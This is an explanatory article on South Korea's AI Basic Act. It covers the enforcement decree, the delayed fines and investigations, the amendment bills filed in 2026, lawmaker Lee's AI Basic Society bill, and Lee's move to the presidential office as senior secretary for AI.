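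The late signature mattered less than it seems, because the ministry had announced on 24 December that it would keep the decree largely as drafted. In a press release about the draft, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) described its approach as "promoting rather than regulating".

### What the decree settled

The decree sets the Article 32 threshold for the most powerful systems at 10^26 operations. The threshold counts all the operations used to train a system, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A computer that performs a billion billion operations per second would need more than three years to reach it.

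The decree calls these systems "high-performance AI", which is easy to confuse with high-impact AI. A very large model that helps decide on loans could be both and fall under both sets of duties. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued in October 2026 that neither category is enough to manage the risks of the most advanced models, which are becoming more general and less predictable.

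The test for high-impact AI has no comparable number. The ministry considers how widely people use a system, how severe and frequent the risks to fundamental rights are, and what is particular about the field, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a 2026 paper by Seungmin Helen Lee for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. These factors are sensible, but they don't give a company a definite answer, so the supplier of hospital scheduling software still has to guess or ask the ministry. Under the draft, the ministry would answer within 30 days, Asia Business Daily reported. South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably create loopholes.

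The decree does require some disclosure to people who are not customers. A company with high-impact AI must post on its website its risk measures, its plan for protecting users and the contact details of the people overseeing the system, although it may withhold trade secrets. A rejected job applicant could therefore read how the supplier of the hiring software says it manages risk and find someone to write to, but would have no right to a reply.

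The decree sets out how companies must notify people and mark AI output, including deepfakes, with a watermark or another label. Seungmin Helen Lee uses the example of Grok to show how little labelling does for victims. In January 2026, people could use Grok, a model from the American company xAI, to turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. The Act would require a label on such a picture but would not stop anyone from making it. Victims have to rely on other laws, including the criminal law on sexual deepfakes.

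### The delay in fines

Companies began asking for more time soon after the Assembly passed the Act. At a science committee hearing in February 2025, the industry called for a grace period of two or three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. In April the ministry considered using the decree to soften its power to investigate companies. One lawmaker proposed delaying the law until January 2029.

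The most important support came from Bae Kyung-hoon, who as head of LG's AI research institute had asked the Assembly in 2024 for a minimal set of standards. By July 2025 he was the nominee for science minister, and he told his confirmation hearing that he supported revising the Act to suspend its provision on fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*). He became minister, and the November draft promised a grace period of at least a year.

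The ministry refused a request to suspend the duties themselves, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). Companies have therefore had to follow the Act since 22 January 2026, even though the ministry does not generally fine them for breaking it.

Besides delaying fines, the ministry is putting off most investigations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters. Putting off investigations is a much bigger concession, because the ministry can't order a company to fix its labels or risk management without investigating first. Until it investigates, compliance with those duties depends on the company's goodwill.

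An exception covers serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, and it could be broad. Hiring software that screens out women violates their rights, for example, but a rejected applicant sees only one decision and would struggle to prove a pattern. The ministry might therefore have to investigate a case before it could tell whether the exception allowed an investigation.

The best argument for the delay is that companies did not know what the law required. Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups in December 2025, and 98% did not feel ready to comply. These answers were self-reported, and start-ups have an obvious interest in more time, but the final decree did not yet exist when they answered. Small firms also rarely have compliance lawyers, and Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* described fears that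 a single investigation could cripple a start-up. The EU had also postponed parts of its law, despite giving companies longer to prepare.

The ministry also promised a support centre for companies and said it would use the time to improve its guidelines based on their feedback, Asia Business Daily reported. It now runs a help desk through a software industry association and has published guidelines on subjects such as high-impact AI, impact assessments and labelling.

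Seungmin Helen Lee, however, argues that the grace period removes the few consequences the law had. The EU's maximum fine is EUR 35 million, more than a thousand times Korea's. The paper recommends phasing in the Korean rules with higher penalties instead of extending the delay.

Staged enforcement seems better than a general delay. A risk management plan for a medical device takes time to build, but telling customers that a product uses AI is easy, and the ministry could have enforced that duty from the first day. It could also have spared start-ups while investigating large companies. The general delay gives the most help to those large companies, which need it least because they have lawyers and can easily afford the fines.

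It is also unclear whether the extra time has solved the problem that justified it. In July 2026, six months after the Act took effect, companies were still complaining about the criteria for high-impact AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). The promised minimum of one year ends in January 2027.

No dated statement by Lee for or against the decree or the delay has been found, including from the October 2025 parliamentary audit. *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다* (정, 2026) lists Lee's main subjects at the audit as oversight of AI spending, a nuclear contract and cuts to research budgets.

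### Amendments to the Act

The Assembly passed the first amendment on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. It reorganised the presidential AI committee, added measures to prepare for artificial general intelligence, and increased support for innovation, for public bodies that adopt AI and for vulnerable groups. It did not change the disputed duties and penalties, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025). The delay in fines that Bae had wanted to write into the law therefore depends on the ministry's enforcement policy, and the ministry should be able to end it without a vote in the Assembly.

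Some of the amendment took effect with the Act in January 2026, and the rest on 21 July. The later part includes help for "AI-vulnerable" people, which mostly concerns access to AI rather than protection from it. The law defines them as people who have difficulty using AI products and services, and promises them a say in policy. Shin & Kim reported that in May the ministry proposed adding job seekers, women returning to work after a career break, farmers, fishers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region. The ministry's reason was that these groups have less access to expensive, powerful AI services.

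Lee is not known to have been the lead sponsor of any amendment to the Act, and it is unclear whether Lee contributed to the one passed in December. 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that other lawmakers filed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, and does not name Lee among the sponsors. On 7 August, seven of the nine were before the science committee and two were still open for public comment.

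| Lead sponsor | Filed in 2026 | What the bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | 25 June | Make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems |
| Lee Hoon-ki, Democratic Party | 26 June | State that developers may use training data that is not personal information |
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | 8 July | Drop the label when AI only helps with simple edits, such as colour correction |
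| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | 21 July | Require security reviews and access controls when public bodies use AI |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | 26 July | Have developers add machine-readable marks, and services add labels people can see |
| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | 3 August | Let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety |
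| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | Summer | Count AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact AI |

Kim Sung-won's bill goes furthest on safety. The state would choose which models to regulate by the danger they pose, which addresses ITIF's complaint that training computation is a poor guide to risk. But developers would find it harder to predict whether their models will be covered, because they can count operations but can't know in advance what officials will consider dangerous.

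Jeon's bill is closest to Lee's original idea of protecting people who are affected by AI but do not choose it. The Act's list covers hiring, but software that assigns shifts after hiring is harder to fit into it, even if that software controls most of an employee's working life. The bill would close that gap for employees and for people who provide labour without being employees.

### Lee's bills outside the Act

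Lee's own later bills mostly created new laws or changed laws other than the AI Basic Act. The Court AI Disclosure Act, from July 2025, was meant to open a court AI tool and similar ones to the whole public, according to Asia Business Daily's *Let's Boost Legal Services with AI*. Korean courts had just introduced the tool, which recommends similar cases when someone enters a case number. The bill's English name misleadingly suggests that judges would have to reveal when they use AI.

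This could still make courts somewhat more accountable. A litigant who can see the same list of cases as the judge could notice if the tool missed an important one. But the litigant would not learn whether the judge used the tool or how much it influenced the ruling. Lee hoped that this bill and the one on legal technology would promote the industry and protect people who use legal services.

Lee had more success with infrastructure. In January 2026, Lee proposed a special law to promote AI data centres. Kim reports that the bill treated them as strategic assets for the country's competitiveness and security. The Assembly merged it with similar bills and passed the combined law in May. It takes effect in March 2027.

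The AI Basic Society bill is a much more ambitious attempt to protect people. Lee and Lee Ju-hee of the Democratic Party filed it on 14 August 2026, along with amendments to two finance laws to provide the legal basis for its fund and levy. *AI 전환 충격 선제 대응한다…이해민, 'AI 기본사회법' 발의* (이, 2026) reports that the bill would require the government to write a national strategy for the shift to AI and a new plan every five years. The bill would also give people legal rights to retraining, help finding new work and a minimum standard of living, and the state could give extra support to regions that the shift hits hard.

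Employers would have to plan how to retrain workers or move them to other jobs. They would also have to give notice and consult before any change in employment above a size set by decree. Companies that did this properly could get tax relief.

Lee's bill would impose these duties on companies that use AI in their own work, which the AI Basic Act largely leaves out. If a bank installed a system to answer customers' calls and no longer needed half of its call centre staff, it would owe duties to the staff under the bill, whereas the Basic Act treats it mainly as a customer for the system.

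The bank might also have to pay a levy, which the bill would place on businesses whose use of AI or automation considerably affects jobs or replaces much of their workers' work. The money would go into a fund to support people through the change, including with retraining. A company could pay less or nothing if it kept its workers, created jobs, or proved that it could not afford the levy.

Neither 이 nor 김 reports a rate or formula for the levy, so it is unclear how much a company would owe. If the levy depended on the number of workers dismissed, a company could avoid it by not replacing people who leave. A new competitor that ran on AI from the start would have nobody to dismiss and might pay nothing, even if it put the bank's whole call centre out of work. A levy on profits or AI spending would cover the competitor, but it would also cover companies whose AI had not replaced anyone.

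Lee's defence of the bill resembles the earlier argument that regulation should promote industry. Lee said that protecting jobs and people's ability to spend lets companies that became more productive with AI keep succeeding. The interests of business and workers do overlap here, because companies need customers with incomes. But a single company gains from dismissing its own workers while its competitors keep paying theirs, so appealing to companies' interests is not enough without a levy.

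Lee promised to listen to both industry and labour as the Assembly debated the bill. Sixteen days later, the president's office announced that Lee was leaving the Assembly.

### The appointment

The post of senior secretary for AI had been empty for months. Ha Jung-woo, its first holder and a former AI executive at Naver Cloud, had left in the spring to run in a by-election, as had the vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee. On 30 August 2026 the president's office nominated Lee for Ha's old job and Ha for the committee. Lee took office on 1 September.

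장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, reports that the government expected Lee to coordinate the ministries and set priorities among them, Ha to develop long-term strategy with companies and researchers, and Bae to run the programmes as science minister. The senior secretary also chairs the council of ministries' chief AI officers, according to the national AI action plan that the Ministry of Science and ICT and the committee published in February 2026.

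Lee's office has secretaries for AI policy, scientific research, population, and climate and energy, so the job is broader than its English title suggests. The science ministry still enforces the AI Basic Act. Lee can press it to investigate a company or end the grace period, but the Act gives the ministry the power to do so.

Some people in the industry worried that the Assembly would lose Lee's expertise. One told 장 that lawmakers still had to write follow-up laws to the Basic Act and rules for particular industries, and that it was unclear who would replace that expertise. The concern is reasonable, since few members have built software for a living. However, Lee, a former Google product manager, had left the science committee for the National Policy Committee by August, before the move to the president's office.

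In a statement on Facebook, Lee claimed to have worked in the Assembly for the development of AI and science and for "the safety of each individual citizen", and named the AI Basic Act and the data centre law as achievements. In the new job, Lee wanted to turn the national AI strategy into industrial innovation and public services that people would notice. The same day, Lee said that people must not "drop out" during the shift to AI and that every decision should put people at the centre, according to 이데일리's *이해민 AI수석 “AI 전환서 사람이 탈락하면 안돼”…‘AI 기본사회법’ 탄력* (2026). 이데일리 predicted in the headline that the appointment would give the AI Basic Society bill momentum.

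On 2 October, Lee chaired the council of chief AI officers for the first time, just after it had grown from 28 government bodies to 42. Lee told members that barriers between ministries slow good policies, and promised to solve practical problems instead of just listening to reports, according to 박 (2026), *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*, in the Electronic Times. The agenda included the government's framework for AI legislation and the protection of personal data in the public sector. Since taking office, Lee has made no known statement on fines, investigations or the content of that framework.

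### Ha Jung-woo and the legislative framework

Ha has spoken more directly about the risks of advanced AI. On 1 October the strategy committee held a seminar on whether to slow AI development, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had warned in September that the technology could outrun human control. *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (서, 2026) reports that Ha called safe frontier AI capability "not a choice but a necessity", both for Korea's place in the global supply chain and for its goal of becoming one of the top three AI powers. Industry speakers said that Korea would only fall further behind if it slowed alone. There is no sign that Lee spoke at the seminar.

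Ha also chaired the meeting on 6 November that adopted the framework for AI legislation. 박 (2026) reported in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* that members of the current Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The framework asks ministries to build on the AI Basic Act, fill the gaps in defence and security law, make rules more predictable for companies and respond at once when AI causes harm. According to 조 (2026) in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*, Ha said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and the public feel safe.

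The part about defence matters most for the old disputes over the Act. According to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다* (2026), the government now plans the kind of separate legislation that the science ministry suggested to critics of the national security exemption in 2024. This is still only a plan, and a defence AI law could just as well make weapons easier to buy as make surveillance harder.

In other fields, the framework tells ministries to consider amending the Basic Act or existing laws before they write new ones. This should reduce duplication, but it lowers the chance of the separate health care and employment laws that Jang wants. The AI Basic Society bill also fits poorly with this preference because it would create a new law.
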